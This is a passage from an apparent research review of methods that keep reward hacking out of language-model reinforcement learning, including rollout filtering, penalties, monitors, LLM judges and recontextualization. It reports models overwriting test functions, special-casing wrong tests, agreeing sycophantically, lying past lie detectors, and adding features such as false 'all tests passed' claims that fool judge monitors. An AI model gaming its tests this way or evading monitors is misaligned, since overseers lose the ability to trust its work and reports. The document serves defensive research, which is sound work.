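This filter is unlikely to prevent reward hacking, however, because its target relies on the same rewards as training. An exploit that earns a high reward has a large positive advantage, so reinforcing it raises the target and the filter keeps it. The method can't trace a behaviour to earlier rounds either. Nautiyal included a baseline that looked only at recent rollouts, and this baseline found none of the bonus rollouts, which all came from early in training.

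Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use a target that doesn't depend on the reward, namely the model's average loss on a validation set of worked solutions of the kind people prefer. In each round, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions. Their method, influence-guided PPO (I-PPO), scores each response by the inner product of its PPO loss gradient and the gradient of the validation loss. It discards the responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

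Shu and colleagues tested I-PPO on five models with between one and eight billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. I-PPO significantly outperformed the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose from 55.7% under PPO to 68.3% under I-PPO. The share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer rose less, from 87.6% to 90.4%. Discarding half the responses at random did worse than I-PPO, so the choice of responses matters.

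The reported uncertainty comes from five runs of each trained model, which seems to mean that answers were sampled repeatedly, not that training was repeated. It may therefore miss the kind of variation that Nautiyal found between training runs. Unlike the PPO baseline, I-PPO also used worked solutions to choose and weight its data, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information.

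The more interesting result for removing unwanted behaviour is that, among responses that reached the right answer, those with negative scores had bad reasoning more often than those with positive scores. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o check these responses for faulty logic, nonsense and skipped steps, and it found such faults in both groups. A reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced all of these responses, so the validation set supplied information that the reward lacked. Whether it would also expose a rigged test depends on whether the exploit's gradient points away from that of honest solutions, and these experiments used reasoning problems rather than exploitable graders.

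### Forecasting training with and without an experience

A developer could train a copy of the model and observe the effect directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does this for small agents in simulated environments. The agents train repeatedly on transitions stored in a replay buffer. Each transition consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

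The method needs some initial data without reward hacking. From these data the agent learns a reward model R, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which predicts the total future reward. Together they score any sequence of n steps:

$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When a new transition's reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. It then runs both from the same starting situations and scores their behaviour with R and Q held fixed. If the copy trained with the transition scores at least as well, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise the method discards it and restarts the episode.

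If the score of each copy is within ε of its true performance, the method always rejects a transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. This guarantee depends on the score's accuracy, so an exploit that the reward model already rewards can pass the check.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three robot simulations. In one grid world, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but it can get more reward by repeatedly pressing a cell that gives a bonus and moving the box down. In one robot simulation, an arm is supposed to reach a target but gets a large bonus for holding its tip in a small region. Ordinary agents learned these exploits. Over ten runs per environment, agents with the forecasting check performed about as well as agents trained on the true objective.

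Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler defence. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions, without checking any transitions. This matched training on the true objective in five of the seven environments. The forecast made the clearest difference in a grid world with a shortcut that loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. There, nine of the ten runs with the frozen reward model did worse than the worst run trained on the true objective. Much of the protection in the other environments may therefore have come from the clean initial data.

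Opryshko and colleagues also compared the agent before and after a single gradient step, but this did not reliably prevent reward hacking. One step barely changes the agent's behaviour, so the two scores are almost the same. The agent starts to use the exploit only after its value function rates the exploit highly, and by then the reward model and value function used to score its behaviour both give the exploit high scores. A forecast over many steps (5,000 in the standard grid-world settings) lets a copy of the agent learn the exploit while the agent's current reward model and value function still rate it poorly. One-step gradient scores might also miss a rollout whose effect appears only after further training.

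Discarding rejected transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. The penalized transitions built up in the buffer and taught the agent to avoid the exploit. The forecasts used the same buffer, so the copies learned to avoid it too. A copy given a new exploit transition then failed to learn the exploit, so the check no longer had a difference in behaviour to detect.

That explanation depends on the agent and its forecasts sharing a buffer. GRPO has no such buffer because it trains on fresh rollouts and then discards them, so the result alone is little reason to prefer filtering to penalties for language models. The forecasts would also be hard to run at the scale of language models. Even with checks only on surprising rewards, they made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot simulations, and each check in the standard grid-world settings took 10,000 updates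 across the two copies.

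## Discarding flagged rollouts

A developer who knows what an unwanted behaviour looks like can use a monitor to check every new rollout for it, then filter out or penalize the flagged rollouts. This doesn't require tracing the behaviour back through training. How well it works depends on where in the calculation the developer removes a rollout and on which rollouts the monitor misses.

### A worked group of four

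Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. One passes by rigging the tests, one passes honestly and two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The monitor flags the rigged attempt. The developer could ignore the flag, remove the rigged attempt before computing the advantages, set its reward to 0, or compute the advantages from all four rewards and then delete the rigged attempt's term from the update (masking).

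| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Honest success | Each failure | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask it after computing advantages | none | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove it before computing advantages | none | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Penalize it to a reward of 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the developer ignores the flag, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the honest solution. Masking stops this, but the hack's reward still counts towards the group average, which is 1/2 instead of the 1/3 that the other three rollouts would average alone. The honest success therefore gets a smaller advantage than it would without the hack, and the failures get a larger negative one. The remaining advantages add up to −1, so on balance the update moves the model away from the rollouts the developer chose to keep.

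Ward and colleagues describe this problem when explaining their method, which also keeps flagged rollouts from updating some of the weights. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, so the unflagged ones have a negative average advantage, which the researchers found bad for stable performance. They therefore exclude flagged rollouts from the group's mean reward but include them in the standard deviation. In the group above, the honest success would then have an advantage of +1.33 and each failure −0.67.

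The hack can become more likely even if the developer removes it beforehand. A much simpler model illustrates this. It can give only three responses: the hack, the honest solution and one failing answer, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of that response's own weight. By the first-order expression for ΔB given earlier, the log-probability of the hack rises by 1.5η if the developer ignores the flag, by 0.63η with masking and by 0.35η with removal beforehand. Only the penalty lowers it, by 0.29η.

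Removing the hack beforehand leaves its own weight unchanged, but training makes the failing answer less likely, and the hack picks up some of the probability that the failing answer loses. The honest solution gains much more (1.77η), so this is no reason to expect hacking to take over. But neither form of filtering pushes against the hack. (A real language model shares its weights between responses, so the sizes would differ.)

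The choice matters more on a problem that the model can't solve. If the hack is the only success in the group, masking it leaves three failures with advantages of −0.58 each and no rollout with a positive advantage. In a simplified model that can only hack or fail, with the same one-in-four chance of hacking, the hack's log-probability would still rise a quarter as fast as it would with no filter. If the developer removes the hack before computing advantages, the three remaining rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training. Setting the hack's reward to 0 also has no effect, because all four rewards are then equal. To discourage the hack, the developer would have to reward it less than an honest failure.

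### Filtering with a perfect monitor

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared filtering with penalties in a programming environment with a single loophole. The model, Qwen3-4B, was given medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so the model could write one that accepted any solution.

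Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Training used 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each problem, so that rate would produce about one attempt every four steps. In every run without an intervention, hacking took over within roughly 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on 79% of test prompts, where the checking function had a different name from the one used in training. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the checking function.

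The perfect monitor in this experiment was a program with access to the real tests. It flagged a rollout if the solution failed the real tests but passed the model's own version. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer. Over three runs of each kind, models trained with the penalty hacked about 0% of the time, and models trained with filtering hacked 0.9%.

*Steering RL Training* describes filtering as removing flagged rollouts "from the reward distribution", which suggests removing them before computing advantages. But its list of changes to the training code includes "advantage screening", which could mean masking.

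The remaining 0.9% is small, but it surprised the researchers because no successful hack had contributed to an update. Attempted hacks became more common during the filtered runs. These are responses that replace the checking function without meeting the full definition of a hack, for example because the solution is also correct. They earn the full reward and the monitor doesn't flag them, so training can reinforce replacing the function. Successful hacks then become more common as a side effect.

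The penalty largely avoided this problem, probably because hacks and attempted hacks share most of the relevant code, so making the hacks less likely also makes the attempts less likely. Filtering doesn't have this effect because it sets the hack's term in the update to zero.

Both perfect interventions produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it, but they suggest that a model may learn something similar to attempted hacking even without a loophole, or that hacking may go along with poor reasoning. The interventions prevented this exploit without losing what the model learned about programming.

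### Random mistakes and their cost

To simulate weaker monitors, *Steering RL Training* flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random, which reduced its accuracy to 90% or 70%. The weakened monitors missed some hacks and flagged some honest rollouts. With equally accurate monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better than filtering did but also did more damage to what the model learned about programming.

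This fits the arithmetic of the worked group. A filter that catches 90% of hacks removes 90% of the direct reinforcement, but the missed hacks still have positive advantages, so the total push towards hacking is weaker but never negative. Penalizing the caught hacks instead of discarding them can outweigh the reinforcement from the missed ones.

Penalties can still fail if they are too small. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calculates average rewards for a later version of the same environment. A response earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, and a flag subtracts 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 when flagged and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average if the model solves roughly 35% of the problems.

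Solving therefore earns more reward than hacking overall. But on a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, and hacking earns more. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also increase the loss whenever the monitor wrongly flags a correct solution.

Hacking should therefore emerge more readily on harder problems, and Wong and colleagues found that it does. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. When hacking emerged on the easier set, it appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending training on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems don't seem to have merely delayed hacking.

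In *Steering RL Training*, most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with hacking rates of 40% to 60%. With the 90% accurate monitor, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, which raised their average hacking rate to 15%. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four filtering runs and one penalty run. Penalties did better by this count, but a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance.

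The results on programming ability are clearer. Models trained with more accurate monitors solved more problems, with a correlation of 0.83 for filtering and 0.75 for penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with filtering did 2.3 percentage points better than models trained with penalties. Filtering out an honest rollout by mistake only leaves the model with less to learn from, while penalizing one trains the model away from everything in it, including good code.

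### Language models as judges

Developers usually have no program that can recognize every hack, so they might ask another language model to read the rollouts. *Steering RL Training* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a prompt that described several ways to cheat. Its accuracy was 67% on held-out examples and fell to about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been honest rollouts that it flagged.

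A penalty based on this judge still protected against hacking, but filtering with it failed to do so in two of three runs. The model learned much less about programming with either intervention than it did with the perfect monitor.

The researchers suggest that filtering can fail because it discards too much. Suppose a batch contains 236 honest rollouts and 20 hacks. If the judge catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags half of the honest rollouts, 118 honest rollouts and two hacks remain, so the proportion of hacks falls. But if it wrongly flags 95% of the honest rollouts, only about 12 remain alongside the two hacks, and the proportion of hacks is almost double what it was before filtering. Because correct solutions are rare on hard problems, a surviving hack may also be the only success left in its group, which in a group of six rollouts would give it an advantage of +2.24.

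The judge was also worse at assessing long responses. In one run, the model's responses grew much longer than in other runs, and the judge missed more hacks. This looks like evasion, but the researchers had too few runs to be sure.

Wong and colleagues (2026) studied evasion with ten runs per condition. Their judge, Qwen3 235B, was much larger than the model being trained, and its prompt described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole. When they used this judge to apply penalties, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Artificial monitors that made random errors, at 90% and 70% accuracy, did as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

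Random errors give the model nothing to exploit, because no feature of a response makes it more likely to escape detection. A judge's errors depend on what it reads. In runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, hacks more often came with features that tended to mislead it:

| Feature of the response | Share of hacks without a monitor | Share of hacks with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
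| Printed test cases with labels | 5% | 21% |
| Printed claim that all tests passed | 0% | 2% |

Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so none of them alone accounts for much of the evasion. They also misled more than one judge. By the end of the training runs that Wong and colleagues examined, Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Three other judges, which had played no part in training, did 30% to 34% worse on the same runs. A developer who used a second judge to check a filtered or penalized model could therefore miss some of the same hacks.

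Accuracy on a fixed set of examples was a poor predictor of which judge would work best. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the accuracy of the more capable ones fell less during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Filtering rollouts instead of penalizing them did not help when the monitor was a judge. It did help when the monitor read the model's activations, but it did not eliminate hacking in that case either.

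### When the exploit is agreement

A rigged test function leaves evidence in the code, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop paper from the same project, adds a second environment where reward hacking is harder to distinguish from a good answer. The model plays a doctor answering patients' questions, and the grader partly rewards it for agreeing with the patient. The paper reports that the best interventions matched the performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase reward hacking.

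In the setup Wong and colleagues describe in their later paper, each question ends with a suggestion from the patient, which is right half the time. One patient who smokes, for instance, suggests that smoking helps strengthen the gums. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches a real physician's answer and 0.5 if it agrees with a wrong suggestion, which counts as reward hacking.

Always answering correctly would earn the most reward, but the model initially got only about a quarter of the training questions right. Always agreeing with the patient would earn 1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, an average of 0.75. Filtering out only the cases where the patient is wrong would leave the cases where agreeing earns the full reward because the patient is right. Training could therefore keep reinforcing agreement, much as it reinforced the habit of replacing the checking function.

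Penalties from a simple judge reduced the sycophancy somewhat. Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, lowered its threshold so that it flagged more responses, and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. This reduced sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without affecting medical accuracy. The same changes worked in a third environment, where the model wrote biographies and was rewarded for detail, which encouraged it to invent facts. The simple judge had not helped there, but the improved one reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 points.

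A judge can therefore work well, but the researchers designed these improvements knowing which exploit they wanted to stop. They also acknowledge that no intervention fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance.

### Blind spots

A monitor may miss one kind of hack entirely. Suppose the second success in the group of four is also a hack, but of this kind. Without any intervention, its advantage is +1. This rises to +1.41 if the developer removes the flagged hack before computing advantages, and to +1.73 if the developer penalizes it instead. In both cases, training reinforces the undetected hack more strongly than it would have without a monitor, because that hack is now the only success in the group.

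Ward and colleagues tested this with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. In one environment, object_qa, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. On questions about colour, the grader also adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor flags answers that contain any of these words except "indeed".

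"A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1, but the monitor flags only the answer with "actually". With no intervention, the model learned to use both words often, while with a penalty on flagged answers, it learned to say "indeed" consistently. The bonus is only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if every answer in a group is correct and some contain "indeed", rewards of 1.0 and 1.1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

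The other environments have the same structure:

| Environment | What earns the extra reward | What the monitor misses | Undetected hacks before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Repeating a phrase too many times | Repetitions with words in between | 0.2% |
| addition | "Indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in an answer to a sum | Answers without "indeed" | 2.8% |
| sort | Copying a list instead of sorting it | Copies with commas or other text between the entries | 3.3% |
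| object_qa | The same four words as in addition | Answers where "indeed" is the only one of the four | 6.4% |
| cities_qa | The same four words as in addition | Answers without "indeed" | 1.5% |
| persona_qa | Flattering words such as "wonderful" | Answers without "beautiful" | 2.0% |

Filtering and penalties both almost eliminated detectable hacks, but the resulting models still hacked at high rates, nearly always in ways that the monitor couldn't detect. The model already produced undetectable hacks before training, so it didn't have to discover a way around the monitor, and training only had to reinforce the hacks that the monitor missed.

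These experiments show that filtering can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties leave undetected hacks, and they say they did not measure how common such cases are in practice. Filtering has the same weakness, although they did not select for it, because undetected hacks still receive their full reward.

Ward and colleagues found the same effect of penalties in Qwen3-8B, on the arithmetic puzzles where the model submits its own test function. The monitor catches test functions that accept any answer, but it misses two other hacks, which are removing the rule that each number may be used only once and replacing the puzzle with an easier one. With a penalty on flagged rollouts, the model stopped submitting tests that accept anything, but it removed the single-use rule in about 26% of rollouts. This pattern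 held when the size of the penalty changed. A developer who used the same monitor to evaluate the model could wrongly conclude that it never hacked. They did not test filtering in this larger model.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a hack. According to Wong and colleagues, such penalties can fail to suppress the hacking and can teach the model to hide it from the monitor. *Steering RL Training* notes that Anthropic had more success with a perfect monitor, using penalties that kept reward hacking from developing into broader misalignment in a large model. Both companies were running experiments and may treat flagged rollouts differently when they train models for release.

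### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A filter applied during reinforcement learning may also come too late. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, some of which may involve cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this contamination and introduced the arithmetic environment that Ward and colleagues later used.

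They first trained eight models with GRPO, without prior fine-tuning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzles, even though they could have earned the same reward by cheating. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often don't hack if they rarely try the exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following a common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Although nobody had asked it to cheat, o4-mini sometimes altered the tests when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The filter couldn't remove these solutions because they passed the altered tests. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

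After fine-tuning on these examples, the models that had previously resisted hacking still almost never hacked. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, most of them began to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking on 96% of puzzles, but Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have made the models more likely to hack, so the results need to be compared with fine-tuning on clean data. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning set for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed close to zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking, more than under any other intervention they tried. This is good evidence that the few hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the later hacking in this model.

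They also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models took longest to start hacking with the 5% set. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with all three sets, while the two Qwen models hacked less with 5% than with the higher proportions. For Llama 3.2 3B, 100 hacks among 2,000 examples therefore had more effect than nearly 200 among 15,599. The proportion seems to matter as well as the number, although the amount of fine-tuning also differed between these experiments.

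The contaminated data may also have influenced which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test function to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test function untouched and changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not fully explain the difference.

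Penalties during reinforcement learning could partly repair the damage. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Even the smallest penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. A penalized hack still earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0, so the penalties probably worked because the model could solve many of the puzzles and earn the full reward. The penalties also relied on perfect detection, which is easy in this environment because every hack changes a file that the model should have left alone.

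Because the fine-tuning dataset is fixed, the developer can check it once, using a slower and more reliable test than would be practical for every rollout. But the clean set in this experiment depended on an exact test for whether each puzzle had been solved honestly. For most tasks, a developer would again have to rely on a monitor, and any hacks it missed would remain in the data.

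## What rollouts teach when no visible fault remains

A rollout that passes a filter can still contain traces of the behaviour the developer wants to keep out. In *Steering RL Training*, attempted hacks became more common even with a perfect monitor, because the filter kept correct solutions that also replaced the checking function. Those attempts were at least visible in the code. Deciding what to do with a rollout is harder when its final answer is honest but its reasoning discusses the tests at length, or raises cheating as an option and then rejects it.

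### Training on honest answers only

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a reward hacker from such rollouts. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One test, for instance, gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to special-case the wrong one by returning the wrong value for that input, and the researchers counted this as a hack.

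They added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, 28% of its responses were hacks. They then sampled ten responses to each problem, used a judge model to identify the hacks, and randomly kept one honest response. After some checks by hand, they had 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

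On held-out problems of the same type, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. This increase depended on changing the prompt. When the researchers left the hack-encouraging prompt in the training examples, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest solutions.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained the model only on hacks, with the encouraging prompt left in. This produced only slightly more hacking than training on the honest examples without the prompt. But the comparison overstates the effect of the honest examples because, as one reader of the post pointed out, a model trained on hacks alongside a request for hacks may mostly learn to follow the request. Training on hacks with the prompt removed produced the most hacking.

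This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of sampled responses, not online reinforcement learning. The researchers confirmed the effect only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They say the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

### Why the change of prompt matters

Some of this follows from the gradients. Let x be the neutral prompt, x′ the prompt that encourages hacking, and q the distribution of honest responses that the model initially gives under x′. If training also uses x′, the average gradient at the first step is

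$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x')\right]=\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{honest}\mid x')$$

A small step along this gradient makes honest responses more likely under x′, which fits the fall in hacking when the prompt stayed in place. If training uses x instead, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=-\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

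where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and q stays fixed. The step moves the model's ordinary responses towards q in every respect at once. The responses in q never hack, which should push hacking down. But the model wrote them under instructions to pass the tests, and its reasoning may reflect that, which could push hacking up.

A model that matched q exactly would never hack on these problems, so the extra hacking must come from learning q only partly. The model may pick up the focus on tests before it learns that the answer is always honest. One reader suggested that a model has weaker expectations about its reasoning than about its final answers, so a little training changes the reasoning more, and the answers then follow the reasoning. Another reader expected hacking to fall again if training went on much longer, and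 running that longer training would be a useful test of this account.

GRPO normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and a group of rollouts that are all correct and honest usually has no effect because their rewards are equal. So training reinforces a focus on tests only if rollouts with that focus tend to earn more than rollouts without it in groups where rewards differ. This could easily happen, because thinking about how the work will be graded may help a model pass honestly as well as dishonestly. Reasoning about grading grew in o3 during a period when successful hacks were very rare, which is consistent with this. That growth is not evidence that such reasoning leads to more hacking.

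### Other explanations for the rise

Azarbal and colleagues think that the reasoning caused much of the effect. Using a judge model, they found that the model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in 50% of the honest responses, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the largest of three numbers. The model reasoned that it should return the first number to satisfy the wrong test, but then wrote a correct function.

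Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this. In a random sample of ten responses, the researchers labelled two as suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be a direct test. Azarbal agreed that this would be informative, but the experiment did not include it. She predicted that halving the number of responses that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in other models.

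Problem selection alone can't explain the rise in hacking. A reader proposed that the filter might remove problems on which the model hacks almost every time, leaving those where a hack is unnatural. On those, talking about hacking may be the closest the model comes to doing it, so the remaining data would contain more of such talk. But the researchers kept one honest response per problem wherever they had one. With ten samples per problem, even a problem the model hacked 80% of the time would have about an 89% chance of staying in the data. The run that kept the encouraging prompt also used filtered responses, and its hacking fell.

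Filtering makes training and testing different. The problems come from the same distribution, but the filter removes hacks from the training responses, while the test counts them. If anything, this difference should make the model more honest.

The responses might also carry a hidden signal that affects only the model that wrote them, as in subliminal learning. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before training. In every model, removing the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on a signal specific to GPT-4o-mini. But it was strongest in that model, so a hidden signal may have contributed.

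The fall in the two GPT-4.1 models also fits the gradient-based account. If a model already hacks often, it has more to unlearn from honest answers and less to learn from reasoning about tests. The claim that honest data can teach hacking is therefore true only of some starting models.

Finally, the filter could have missed some hacks. Azarbal read many of the examples, searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, but one or two more could have remained. However, the few hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data led to hacking only after reinforcement learning began. The multiple-choice version is better evidence against this explanation. In it, the model chose between an honest and a special-cased solution, so the researchers could identify every hack without a judge, and they saw the same effect.

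Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, so what a model learns depends on why it acted as well as what it did. One reader objected that this goes beyond the experiment. Training on a text makes its tokens more likely through whatever internal computation is easiest, which may not be the one that originally produced them. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that written reasoning about hacking can teach a model to hack even when the answer is honest. A developer who filters only on the final answer would miss such reasoning.

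### Reversing the prompts

If sampling under a bad prompt and training under a neutral one makes a model worse, the reverse might make it better. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, call this reversal recontextualization. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages a behaviour, and the reward function scores them as usual. The algorithm then computes the update as if the model had written them under a more permissive prompt:

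$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_{\text{train}}),\qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{gen}})$$

For example, x_gen might be an instruction to be honest with the user, and x_train an instruction to lie. One of the two prompts can also be neutral, as long as x_train is the more permissive one. If a lie earns a high reward, the update makes lying more likely when the model is instructed to lie, which may have less effect on its behavior without that instruction. Unlike inoculation prompting, recontextualization adds a contrast between the training prompt and the prompt used for sampling.

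The developer needs some idea of what the reward might wrongly encourage, but doesn't need a monitor to flag individual rollouts. A vague idea may be enough. In one experiment, a general request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the particular way to cheat on each task.

Only one of the four main experiments used GRPO. Its reward came from a model trained using a lie detector, a simple probe that detected 70% of lies. The reward model learned to score undetected lies above the truth and detected lies below it, so training could teach the policy to evade the detector. Azarbal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 300 steps with three pairs of prompts: honest then lie, honest then neutral, and neutral then lie.

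All three pairs produced less deception and a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary training. They also achieved a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary training with a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. A penalty strong enough to prevent the deception also limited how much the model improved its training reward.

The researchers later found that recontextualization had benefited from an interaction with GRPO's clipping, which further restrained the updates, so the change of prompt may explain only part of the benefit. Recontextualization also differs from a simple reversal of the earlier fine-tuning experiment. That experiment gave every response the same positive weight, so training pulled the model towards the responses as a whole. In GRPO, only the difference between better- and worse-scoring responses matters, and with recontextualization the model learns that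 difference under another prompt.

The other experiments used supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses. One used School of Reward Hacks, a collection of tasks whose prompts describe an exploitable scoring rule, such as grading a thank-you note by how many words like "grateful" it contains. Azarbal and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each task from GPT-4.1-mini and trained on the best according to that rule. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming of the rule, even when the prompt discouraged it. Recontextualization reduced gaming below its level before training. A training prompt unrelated to the exploit did not help.

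In another experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base went through three rounds of sampling, selection and fine-tuning with a reward for both quality and sycophancy. On prompts designed to test for sycophancy, recontextualization reduced it without lowering quality.

Recontextualization has a cost if the reward is already good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary GRPO reduced deception by itself:

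| Training with the stronger detector | Deception rate | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization (neutral, then lie) | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception is about one and a half standard errors and the difference in reward is just under two, so both could be due to chance. But these results give no reason to use recontextualization with a reward that already works.

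Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions. In the GRPO experiment with the weaker detector, only 25% of the responses were deceptive at the start, but the training prompt always included an instruction to lie, so the model could learn to ignore the prompt's instructions. Instruction following declined in that experiment relative to ordinary training. In the sycophancy experiment, scores on a test of precise instructions fell from 60.1 to 57.6 with ordinary training and to about 55.5 with recontextualization. Recontextualized models are also less willing to misbehave on request, which could make it harder for a developer to search a training environment for exploits.

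The researchers also worry that the method's effect could wear off in long training runs if the two prompts come to produce the same behaviour, although they haven't seen this happen. None of these experiments combined recontextualization with filtering.

### Ordinary coding practice

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by repairing the training environment so that hacks earn no reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* provides some evidence of what a model learns in that case. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including to be honest and never game an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the rules. One version of the model learned that the rules applied only because its constitution assigned them, and another learned to derive them from loyalty to America.

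Both versions then went through 50 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In one condition, the tasks were hackable. In the other, the model fixed bugs in software projects, and the training system restored the original tests before grading so that editing them would not help. Nobody designed these bug-fixing tasks to be hackable, but some rewarded solutions may still have been dishonest. Restoring the tests would not prevent the model from copying a published fix, for example.

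The bug-fixing tasks taught far less cheating on coding benchmarks than the hackable ones, as described earlier, but some other measures got worse. The version with assigned rules gamed 30% of the School of Reward Hacks tasks after this training, up from 23%. Both versions also lied more on MASK, a test of whether a model asserts things it believes to be false:

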